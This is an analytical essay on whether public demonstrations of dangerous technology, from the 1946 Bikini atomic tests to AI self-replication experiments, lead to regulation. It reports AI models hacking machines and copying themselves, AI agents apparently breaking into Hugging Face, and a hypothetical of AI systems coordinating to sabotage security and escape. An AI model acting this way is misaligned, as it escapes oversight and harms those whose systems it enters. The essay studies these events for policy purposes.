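# Do demonstrations of dangerous capabilities drive or undermine the regulation of advanced technology?

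## What counts as a demonstration, and what counts as regulation?

People who build or study a powerful technology sometimes set out to show that it can do something dangerous. States have done this with weapons, biologists with viruses, security researchers with other people's software, and AI researchers with language models. Some hope these demonstrations will lead to regulation, while their critics expect them to lead to rivals, imitators or secrecy instead.

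In July 1946 the United States set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one above and one below the surface of a lagoon that held more than 90 target ships. The declared aim was to study the weapon's effects on ships and equipment, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Crossroads*. But the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided to publicize the tests before they appointed a commander, and that more than a hundred reporters came.

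Eighty years later, Palisade Research, a US group that studies AI risks, ran a much cheaper experiment. Its researchers told AI systems to break into a second computer and install a working copy of themselves there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The best freely downloadable model succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse, on hardware that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

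Both events were demonstrations. In a demonstration, someone deliberately shows an audience that a technology can do a particular thing. That capability is dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm when someone misuses it or nobody controls it.

### Warnings, forecasts, evaluations and incidents

A verbal warning gives the audience an argument and asks for trust. A demonstration gives them something to look at.

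A forecast is a claim about when something will happen, or how likely it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that officials tend to make little use of forecasts. One reason they give is that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't help an official judge whether a given decision would change that chance. They advise governments to reassess their plans in response to things people can observe, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, which would be a demonstration of capability.

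People can disagree about whether a piece of research is a forecast or a demonstration. In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said that small AI models might be months away from being able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices, and presented experiments alongside the claim. Critics answered that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran somewhere else, so no self-replication had taken place (The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out both sides). If the critics are right, Anthropic published a forecast illustrated by experiments, not a demonstration of self-replication.

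A routine evaluation is a test that someone repeats to track a capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models such testing as an early-warning system and simulates two failures of measurement, in which the testers' estimate of the danger drifts away from the truth or they are late to notice that a system has crossed a threshold. A demonstration can fail even when the measurement is perfect, because nobody watched or nobody cared. The same experiment can start as an evaluation and become a demonstration once somebody takes the result to a parliament.

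An incident is an unplanned event in which a technology does something harmful or unauthorised. In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own AI agents had probably done it. The break-in revealed a capability, but nobody had staged it for that purpose.

The term "warning shot", common in debates on AI, covers more than one of these categories. It means an event, planned or not, that reveals a serious danger while the damage is still limited. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that argues against waiting for one, lists candidates including staged demonstrations, accidents and whistleblowing by company employees. That breadth suits the essay's purpose, but anyone deciding whether to stage a demonstration needs to distinguish it from an incident,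 because somebody chooses to stage a demonstration and is responsible for the consequences.

### Three things a demonstration can show

A demonstration may show that something is possible at all, or that it works under real conditions against people trying to prevent it. With AI, it may also show that a system does it unprompted.

The secret Trinity test of 1945 settled the first point for the atomic bomb, but only among the few people who knew of it. The bombing of Hiroshima then settled the second point publicly. The 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll added little except evidence of the bomb's effects on ships. The third point does not apply, since a bomb has no tendencies of its own.

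AI is different in that researchers distinguish a system's capability (whether it can do something if it tries) from its propensity (whether it tries). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as separate things to assess and says the science of both is at an early stage. Capability can evidently grow a lot without propensity growing too. Air and colleagues, who say explicitly that they measured capability, also report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the capability it measured rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

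The Palisade experiment shows little about real conditions. The researchers built the target machines, gave each a single easy flaw and no defences, and told the AI system which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He did not dispute that the result was probably a first. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said in the same article that the world was rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. That is a forecast about real conditions and unprompted behaviour, whereas the experiment shows only that self-replication is possible. In many disputes over AI demonstrations, one side defends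 what the experiment established while the other attacks conclusions drawn from it.

Unprompted behaviour is the hardest of the three to show and probably the most alarming. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an online discussion, classes an AI that talks about escape plans only "when sufficiently prompted" as a weak warning, and reserves the strong ones for systems that people catch in the act. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, evaluators at METR, a research organisation, studied four AI companies and concluded in 2026 that current models have the means, motive and opportunity to run small operations of their own inside the company that built them. Means correspond roughly to capability, motive to propensity, and opportunity to conditions.

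### Who is watching

The obvious audiences for demonstrations are the public and lawmakers. "We build demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public," said Palisade's research lead, Volkov (2025), in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, had research groups from 14 universities present interactive demonstrations of AI risks in a House of Representatives office building.

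Rival states also watch demonstrations, sometimes by invitation. Acheson's State Department *Circular telegram* (1946) announced that every member of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union, could send observers to Bikini. One of the Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were "not afraid", according to documents the National Security Archive published.

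A demonstration can unintentionally reach people who would misuse what they learn from it. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, as opposed to just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. A demonstrator can choose whom to address but has much less control over who else learns of the demonstration, and the same demonstration may reassure a lawmaker, spur a rival and instruct a criminal.

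### Five steps of outcome

Regulation means rules that bind developers or states and carry some means of enforcement. A good deal can happen short of that, and people who claim that a demonstration "worked" often mean quite different things. The possible outcomes form a scale:

1. Attention: the press, the public or officials take notice.
2. Proposal: somebody with standing puts forward a specific measure, such as a bill or a draft treaty.
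3. Voluntary commitment: developers or states promise to do or refrain from something, and may withdraw the promise.
4. Binding rule: a law or treaty is in force and provides some means of enforcement.
5. Enforced rule: an authority inspects, penalises or blocks in practice, and those bound by the rule change what they do.

Press coverage of the Palisade experiment, such as Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), belongs on the first step. The third step is easy to reverse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety promises the company makes to itself and the public, once listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The company needed no one's permission when it downgraded that trigger in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, two changes that Air and colleagues record.

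The difference between the last two steps is easy to overlook. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as cases in which the world agreed to forgo something dangerous. Both are binding. The protocol phased the substances out, but the convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council.

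The scale measures how firmly a rule binds, not whether the rule is good or what harm was done along the way. A demonstration might lead to an enforced law and also start a race, in which rivals gain by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. Anyone using the scale has to record such effects separately.

### From demonstration to rule

A demonstration leads to an effective rule only if its audience sees it, believes it and judges the danger urgent. Somebody must also find a workable measure to address the danger, a legislature or a group of states must adopt it, and an authority must enforce it.

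Any of these links can fail, starting with the first. Palisade writes in its appeal for support, *Help keep AI under human control*, that many central results on AI capabilities have not reached audiences in Washington at all. Getting an audience to believe a result takes a different kind of work. Volkov says that a result that goes before the Senate will attract people who want to discredit it, so his team has an independent provider record every exchange with a model to prevent anyone from altering the transcripts afterwards.

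How urgent an event feels seems to depend more on its effect on daily life than on its technical severity. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks, both of them incidents rather than demonstrations. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, did no physical damage, but it caused queues at petrol stations and the White House got involved. The 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians made little lasting impression outside security circles.

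The same essay gives eight conditions for a successful warning, and most of them fit somewhere in this chain. The exception is "backlash", which requires that the event turn people against further AI development. This condition suits the essay's aim of halting frontier development, but it is too strict for regulation in general, since people can want rules for a technology they are glad to have.

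A little arithmetic shows why the later links deserve as much thought as the first. Let p₁ to p₆ stand for the chance that each link holds, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance of an effective rule is then their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If every link has a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure), P is about 26 percent. If nobody has a workable measure ready and p₄ is only 0.1, P falls to about 3 percent, and a perfect demonstration, one that everyone sees and believes, raises it only to about 5 percent. Drafting a decent measure in advance would raise P far more. A trigger rule goes further by moving part of the chain to before the demonstration. It is a commitment or law, made in advance, that requires a set response once someone has shown a named capability.

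### Why cause is hard to establish

A demonstration may precede a rule without causing it. To tell whether it did cause the rule, we would need to know what would have happened without the demonstration, which no one can observe. Historians and political scientists often face this problem, but it is unusually bad here.

The cases are few, and they come from technologies and decades that have little in common. In 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed a historical study of warnings and the reactions to them among their open research questions.

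Demonstrations also tend to arrive when concern is already rising. *Warning shots*, an essay from 2026, reports that worry about AI had grown over more than 15 years and "very fast since the start of 2026". Palisade published its experiment that May. Any AI law passed afterwards will also have followed many other developments, so its timing alone can't show that the experiment led to it. Officials' interest may even influence which demonstrations are done. Palisade's account of its work mentions capabilities that policymakers "frequently ask about", and a group that demonstrates what officials already ask about will find them receptive. *Warning shots* adds that governments seem to have understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, which is a reason to be careful about crediting later controls to the sight of the explosions.

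The effect of a demonstration also depends on what people believed beforehand. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* describes how ChatGPT persuaded its writer at once of how near powerful AI was, but only after years of thinking about what such an event would mean: "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". This is one person's memory, but it describes something general. A demonstration can complete a change of mind that began long before, and an observer who sees only the demonstration will overrate its effect.

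Finally, people forget the failures. The same writer counts several "flubbed" warnings that came to nothing because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. An afternoon of exhibits in a congressional office building leaves only a press statement, while museums and archives preserve the memory of the Bikini nuclear tests. If nine in ten demonstrations are forgotten and historians write about the tenth, demonstrations will seem to matter nearly every time. Researchers can correct for this by starting with the demonstrations and tracing what followed, instead of starting with the laws and looking back for a dramatic origin.

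To judge whether a demonstration led to a rule, it helps to know whether a draft of the rule had stalled before the demonstration, whether officials said at the time that the demonstration had changed their minds, and whether regulation moved at the same pace in a comparable country or field that had no such event. A mention in a bill's preamble is weaker evidence, because sponsors will cite a vivid event whether or not it influenced the bill.

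We can then use evidence to test whether showing a dangerous capability to a particular audience moves regulation of that technology higher on the five-step scale, within a stated number of years, than it would have moved otherwise. If a stalled measure advances soon after the demonstration and officials cite the demonstration as their reason, that would be evidence that it does. A measure that continues on its existing course would suggest no effect. The demonstration may have worked against regulation, even if it drew wide attention, if rivals speed up, results are classified, the capability spreads, or lawmakers weaken a rule for fear of falling behind.

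## How can a demonstration lead to regulation?

A demonstration can lead to regulation in four ways. It can change what lawmakers believe. It can show them that their colleagues have seen the same evidence, which sometimes matters more. It can move a problem up a crowded agenda. And it can trigger requirements that a legislature or a company adopted in advance. A demonstration can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a lawmaker who has believed in a danger for years may learn nothing from a demonstration, but it may still get her bill a hearing.

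### Changed beliefs

A lawmaker might think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real before researchers show her an experiment that points to it. How much she should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

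new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the experiment would succeed 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent if it weren't. The ratio is 4, so a success raises her odds to 4 to 9 and her probability from 10 percent to 4/13, or about 31 percent. Suppose instead that the researchers had picked an easy test that would succeed 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent if it weren't. The ratio is 1.5, so a success raises her odds to only 1.5 to 9 and her probability to about 14 percent. The easy test was more likely to give the researchers something to show, but she learns much less from it.

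Her starting point matters too. After the harder test, a colleague who began at 1 percent should move to about 4 percent, and one who began at 50 percent should move to 80. They end up further apart even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

Selective reporting can make even a hard test weak evidence. If the researchers tried ten independent versions of the test and showed only a success, they would almost certainly have had a success to show if the danger were real, but they would also have had one 89 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio of these probabilities falls to about 1.1, so the lawmaker should raise her estimate that the danger is real from 10 percent to only 11. This is why the success rate in Palisade's self-replication experiment is more useful to her than a video of one successful run.

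People seem to change their minds most when a subject is new to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 percent lowered it. The experts had presumably heard the arguments already, so the talk gave them less reason to raise their estimates. But the audience chose to attend, and it heard arguments rather than seeing a demonstration. A new experimental result would at least have been news to the experts too.

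### Common knowledge

Researchers could convince every member of a legislature and still see a bill fail. Suppose that a member who backs the bill gains one unit of whatever she cares about if it passes, and loses two if it fails, having annoyed an industry for nothing. If q is her estimate of the chance that it passes, backing it pays only when

q − 2(1 − q) > 0

that is, when q is above two thirds. Private briefings may persuade each member that the danger is real and leave each of them guessing that the others have doubts. Then q stays low and nobody moves. A public hearing with the same evidence can raise q, because each member watches the others watching.

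A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Public events such as demonstrations create common knowledge better than confidential reports do, even when the reports have more readers. Officials who attended a demonstration can't claim later that nobody warned them, because others know they were there. This gives even doubtful officials a reason to act, or at least to appear to act.

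Companies and states face a similar problem when each would accept a burdensome safeguard if its rivals did. Common knowledge helps less in this case, because a rival who understands the danger may still decide to continue. Observers may also interpret the same demonstration differently. The United States invited foreign observers to Bikini, so they knew what the others had watched, but the Soviet observer Alexandrov saw the test as an attempt at intimidation.

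### Getting onto the agenda

Governments can attend to only a few problems at once, so they leave most known problems alone most of the time. Political scientists have several theories of how a problem comes to a government's attention.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people in and around the US federal government to describe policymaking as three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, often for years before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A new rule becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short opening, which Kingdon called a policy window.

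On this account, a demonstration affects only the problem stream. It should lead to a rule if a draft already exists and the politics are favourable, and otherwise fade. Kingdon also doubted that a dramatic event could put a subject on the agenda by itself. He thought such events mostly reinforced something people already suspected, or mattered because similar events followed. The account also implies that a demonstration can be useful long after it happens, since an advocate can cite it if an election opens a policy window.

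A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. In the usual academic definition, the public and officials learn of it at nearly the same time, so a confidential demonstration for ministers doesn't qualify, even if it frightens them. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, stresses how organised groups respond to such events, with some trying to expand the issue and others trying to contain it. On this account, a demonstration would draw a burst of attention followed by a fight over its meaning, and the outcome would depend heavily on which groups got involved.

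In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In their account, policy is stable while a small circle of agencies, committees and firms controls an issue, shares a favourable image of it and withstands most outside pressure. Policy changes quickly once that image worsens and opponents find a court or another committee that will hear them, because each defeat for the circle invites further attacks. US civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. Its image had worsened and its supporters had begun to lose control of the issue well before the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979.

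If Baumgartner and Jones are right, little change will follow most demonstrations, very large changes will follow a few, and the quality of the demonstration will explain little of the difference. This makes the theory hard to test, because one would expect to see five demonstrations without a response whether a sudden shift was about to happen or demonstrations had no effect at all.

Someone who has just demonstrated a dangerous capability would act differently depending on which theory they followed. Following Kingdon, they would take a drafted bill to a sympathetic committee. Following Birkland, they would call their allies before the opposition called its own. Following Baumgartner and Jones, they might look for a court or state legislature where the industry had fewer supporters.

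### What happens after disasters

Most of the evidence on dramatic events comes from disasters, because there are many of them and nobody stages them. Birkland found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. His *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and the differences between them are large.

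MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book set out his model, in which attention depends on media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many people speak up about it and the tone of what they say about policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which the slides attribute to earthquakes involving more "politics". Testimony in Congress gives some idea of what that means. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, but when they discussed earthquakes in general, their main subject was the federal programme for reducing earthquake risk. With hurricanes, the main subject was relief in both cases. Hurricanes had much less of a constituency of scientists and engineers with a preventive programme to promote than earthquakes did.

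The clearest case of a stalled measure passing after an accident involves an oil spill. Congress had argued over liability for spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Nuclear power, by contrast, already had two organised, opposing camps before anything went wrong, so when an accident happened, they argued about it.

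Birkland mostly measured attention, the lowest step on the five-step scale. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied a higher step, whether disasters improve policy. They used a United Nations agreement under which governments scored their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive). For 85 countries, they compared the hazards of 2007 to 2011 with the change in scores between that period and 2011 to 2015. They measured each country's hazards against its own long-term average.

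About three quarters of the countries raised their scores. Those with more frequent or more severe hazards did no better than the rest, and if anything slightly worse. This held across income levels, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Individual countries differed a great deal. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their 30-year averages. Chile then reported a rise of 0.85 points, the second largest. Japan, which had just been through the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, reported no change. The largest rise came in Swaziland, where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

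The result is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe naturally produces reform, but it is weaker than it looks. Governments scored themselves, and the scores are so broad that Japan's didn't change when it set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012. The study's baseline also covers the same years as the disasters. If a country suffered an earthquake in 2008 and passed a strong law in 2009, the law would raise the baseline score and make the later improvement look smaller. In Kingdon's theory, policy windows close quickly, so the study may have missed exactly the reforms that disasters are most likely to cause.

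Like a disaster, a demonstration can be sudden and public, and rival groups will fight over what it means. But a well-run demonstration kills no one, and damage and deaths are part of what drives attention in Birkland's model. Critics can also dismiss a demonstration as a stunt, which is hard to do with an earthquake. On these grounds, demonstrations should be less likely than disasters to lead to regulation.

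There are also reasons to expect demonstrations to lead to regulation more often than disasters do. A demonstration leaves no victims to help and nothing to rebuild, so relief and recovery don't compete with prevention for hearing time or money. Nohrstedt and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that countries with frequent disasters fund recovery at the expense of prevention, though their own data can't confirm this. A demonstration may also be more informative. A government learns little from another flood in a country that floods every few years; in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio could be much higher for the first working example of a capability that many experts doubted. Demonstrators can also choose the date, so they can wait until somebody has drafted a bill. For these reasons, the disaster data are a poor basis for estimating how often demonstrations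 lead to regulation.

### Do people who see the evidence want rules?

The ideal experiment would show a real demonstration to a random half of a large sample, then ask everyone for their views on specific rules. None of the following studies does exactly this, but several come close.

Warnings can change people's views of AI within a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited online, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms alters opinions. They found little sign that it does. But opinions shifted substantially among 97 participants who were given articles about catastrophic risks from AI, as a check that opinions could move at all. The researchers asked about loss of control, responsibility for harm, job replacement, safety testing and AI's overall effect on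 society, but not about support for regulation.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Participants who read positive messages about AI's environmental effects became more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. A short message can therefore shift support for regulation, but these messages were about energy and the environment rather than dangerous capabilities.

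Making a danger vivid doesn't reliably make people want a policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people and an AI system together wrote stories about the participants' own lives under different policies. In the experiment on satellite cybersecurity, with 894 participants, the stories moved attitudes to policy by 0.54 standard deviations relative to people who read an expert's story on the same topic, and by 0.67 relative to people who co-wrote about something unrelated. An effect of 0.54 would put the average participant above roughly 70 percent of the comparison group, which is large for an exercise of this kind. In the experiment on science funding, with 1,007 participants, the corresponding effects were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant. Yet the stories made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments.

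*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) offers similar evidence on climate change. Its narratives increased participants' empathy with people living in 2050 but did not detectably change their support for climate policy. Perhaps this is because many people have settled views on the climate, while few have firm opinions on satellite cybersecurity, just as the newcomers at Harvard changed their views and the experts didn't. If this guess is right, a demonstration increases support most while its subject is still unfamiliar.

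The kind of danger also seems to matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, across all demographic groups, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and human extinction the least. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a professional interest in mobilising people, which is a different aim from informing them. Dramatic warnings do not seem to distract people from more immediate harms, however. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments, which had more than 10,000 American and British participants according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities.

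One message test did use a real AI incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that begins with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves to the break-in, and ends with remedies such as government testing and mandatory incident reports. Engagious reports that this story works with men and women of both ideologies. Because the break-in is only one part of the story, this result doesn't show how much it contributes.

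*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk favour regulating it more. This is a correlation, and a general liking for rules could produce both answers. Even the less popular designs for regulation scored above the midpoint of the scale, which may be the more useful finding. If most people already want rules, fewer people are left for a demonstration to persuade.

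Fewer people treat AI regulation as a priority than support it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment when asked about important problems, and that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots. The main effect of a demonstration may therefore be to make people who already support regulation start to care about it, which an experiment that measures only support would miss. Such an experiment would also miss any common knowledge a demonstration creates, because each participant reads alone.

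### Trigger rules

A trigger rule doesn't depend on public concern at the time of the demonstration, because the debate over how to respond has already happened. To work, the rule must specify a capability, the test that counts as showing it, who runs the test and who judges the result. It must also set the response and a deadline, and specify who, if anyone, can suspend it. When the demonstration comes, the authority only has to decide whether the system has shown the specified capability.

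A trigger rule passed in advance shortens the six-link chain from demonstration to effective rule. If each link has a 0.8 chance of holding, the full chain has about a 26 percent chance of success. Once a legislature has judged the danger urgent, found a measure and adopted it, the authority only has to see the result, believe it and enforce the rule. The chance of success for these three remaining links is about 51 percent. The legislature still has to pass the trigger rule, so the gain depends on whether passing a rule is easier before a demonstration than after it.

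People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree in advance on what to do if it appears. A company that puts the chance of a capability arriving at 5 percent will expect to pay, on average, only a twentieth of the cost of the response, while a lawmaker who puts it at 80 percent will think she has won a substantial concession. But once the capability arrives, the company has a strong reason to try to renegotiate.

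The Delaney Clause of 1958, part of US food law, forbids regulators to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever its benefits. In 1977, after Canadian researchers found tumours in rats that had eaten saccharin, the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener, as the clause required. Consumers protested, so Congress blocked the ban before the end of the year and required a warning label instead.

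Sarma and colleagues argue that AI security policy should respond to capabilities when someone demonstrates them, without waiting for products. They consider a model that can help design dangerous pathogens a concern as soon as it exists, so they say governments need access to test systems before release. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute in real time how much a threshold matters, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone.

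That last observation is weak evidence against trigger rules, because legislatures had attached no consequences to those milestones. It is better evidence of what happens without such rules. The difficulty of specifying thresholds is a better objection, and it deserves to be taken seriously even though language models drafted most of the study's text, as its authors disclose. The objection is strongest against severe responses. A rule that bans a whole class of systems because of a disputed test result will do a lot of damage if the test was bad. A rule that delays a release for sixty days while a regulator repeats the test would do far less damage, and lawmakers would have less reason to override it.

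Trigger rules also give a developer that runs its own tests an incentive to search less thoroughly for a capability, or to choose a test that its system will fail, because finding the capability would require it to stop work. If the rule is only a voluntary commitment, the developer can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for autonomous replication. A legislature can address both problems by giving an outside body the right to run the test and allowing only the legislature to amend the rule.

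## Why might a convincing demonstration change little?

Nate Soares (2022) argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that governments wasted the warning about dangerous biology they got from the 2020 pandemic, so they would probably waste one about AI too. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He was writing about warning shots in general, but his argument should apply even more strongly to demonstrations, which do far less harm than a pandemic and so frighten fewer people.

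His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. COVID-19 was a warning shot. By his figures it cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. An adequate response should have been easy. Governments could have banned gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new abilities and in its most disputed form makes viruses more dangerous. Public money often pays for this work, and he thought hardly anyone except a few researchers wanted it.
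3. Advocates pushed for such measures, and governments did almost nothing.
4. Regulating AI is far harder, because enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. A government that fails at an easy task after a warning will fail at a harder one.

Soares considered whether people who share his concerns might hold more senior posts by the next warning. He had some sympathy for this idea but wanted to hear why their voices would be "so much louder and more effectual in 2041 than they were in 2021".

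### Which premises hold up?

The claim that a ban would have been easy is doubtful. Evans and Muldoon (2021) point out that gain-of-function experiments are common and range from harmless work on bacteria to work on potential pandemic viruses. In one case, researchers altered the MERS virus to infect mice so that they could study the human disease. A legislature would have to decide which experiments to ban, and Soares himself acknowledged that specialists might name better targets.

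It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried to change policy. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, asked which campaigns it was referring to. One who had spent the pandemic in Britain came away thinking that policy was easy to influence. Another described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's Build Back Better bill, and thought advocates had done too little to build grassroots support. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. So a government could act, although it took five years and a later president can reverse the order.

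Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that a government can be bad at one thing and good at something harder. He and other readers suggested examples such as preparations for the "Y2K" computer bug, the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting substances, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear case is the most telling, because states had much stronger reasons to want the bomb than anyone has to want gain-of-function research. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep it from others and could put pressure on smaller states. AI may be hard to ban because a great many people want it. One reader recalled that Anders Sandberg, who had studied past bans, found that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

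A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never claimed governments fail at everything. On the defender's reading, Soares's argument was that AI requires governments to perform better than any government ever has, and that the pandemic was the best available test of whether advocates could get them to do so.

Events since 2022 have most weakened the inference from biology to AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) records that the EU passed its AI Act in March 2024 and South Korea passed its AI Basic Act that December. Neither the EU nor South Korea had first banned gain-of-function research or suffered an AI disaster. Soares could rightly reply that these laws fall far short of what he thinks necessary, since neither aims to halt the development of more capable systems. His argument gives strong reason to doubt that a demonstration will lead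 to a worldwide halt, but little reason to doubt that one could lead to mandatory incident reports.

His claim about commercial interests has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. It also reports that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in early 2026.

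### Would developers stop?

Some readers thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, hoped a warning would change what AI companies do, whether or not a law followed. Thomas Larsen estimated an 80 percent chance of a substantial shift towards safety after a warning, mostly because he expected AI researchers to change their minds.

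Eli Lifland, a forecaster, was less hopeful. He estimated a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready and a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, or about an 18 percent chance of both. He then gave such a plan only a 5 percent chance of making the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Both men were guessing quickly and not estimating quite the same thing. But Larsen expected developers to react largely on their own, while Lifland assumed that somebody would have to get them to react.

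In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions whether developers would act on such a discovery. He imagines a company whose AI systems do most of its research. The company finds clear evidence that they coordinated an attempt to sabotage its security and copy themselves outside its control. The safety staff want to take the systems out of use, but executives and national security officials object that foreign rivals won't stop, that a single attempt may have been role-play or a quirk of training, and that engineers can train the behaviour away.

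Shlegeris thinks the objectors could easily win. Their case is simple, while the safety staff have to explain why a system that behaves well nearly all the time may still be trying to escape. He compares climate change, where solid science and near-agreement among experts have not made it easy to win support for expensive measures. He expects real cases to be harder still, because the behaviour will be more ambiguous, people will have grown used to clumsy escape attempts by weaker systems, and the company may keep the details secret, leaving outsiders little evidence to campaign with.

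One contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* takes the opposite view, that it would be warning enough if developers caught a model subverting security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. Shlegeris's prediction seems more plausible, because he says who would object and what they stand to lose.

Developers do respond to evidence when they don't have to give up too much. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests were inconclusive and they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But adding safeguards is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the system that does most of a company's research, so this example doesn't show what would happen in Shlegeris's case.

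### How a warning loses its force

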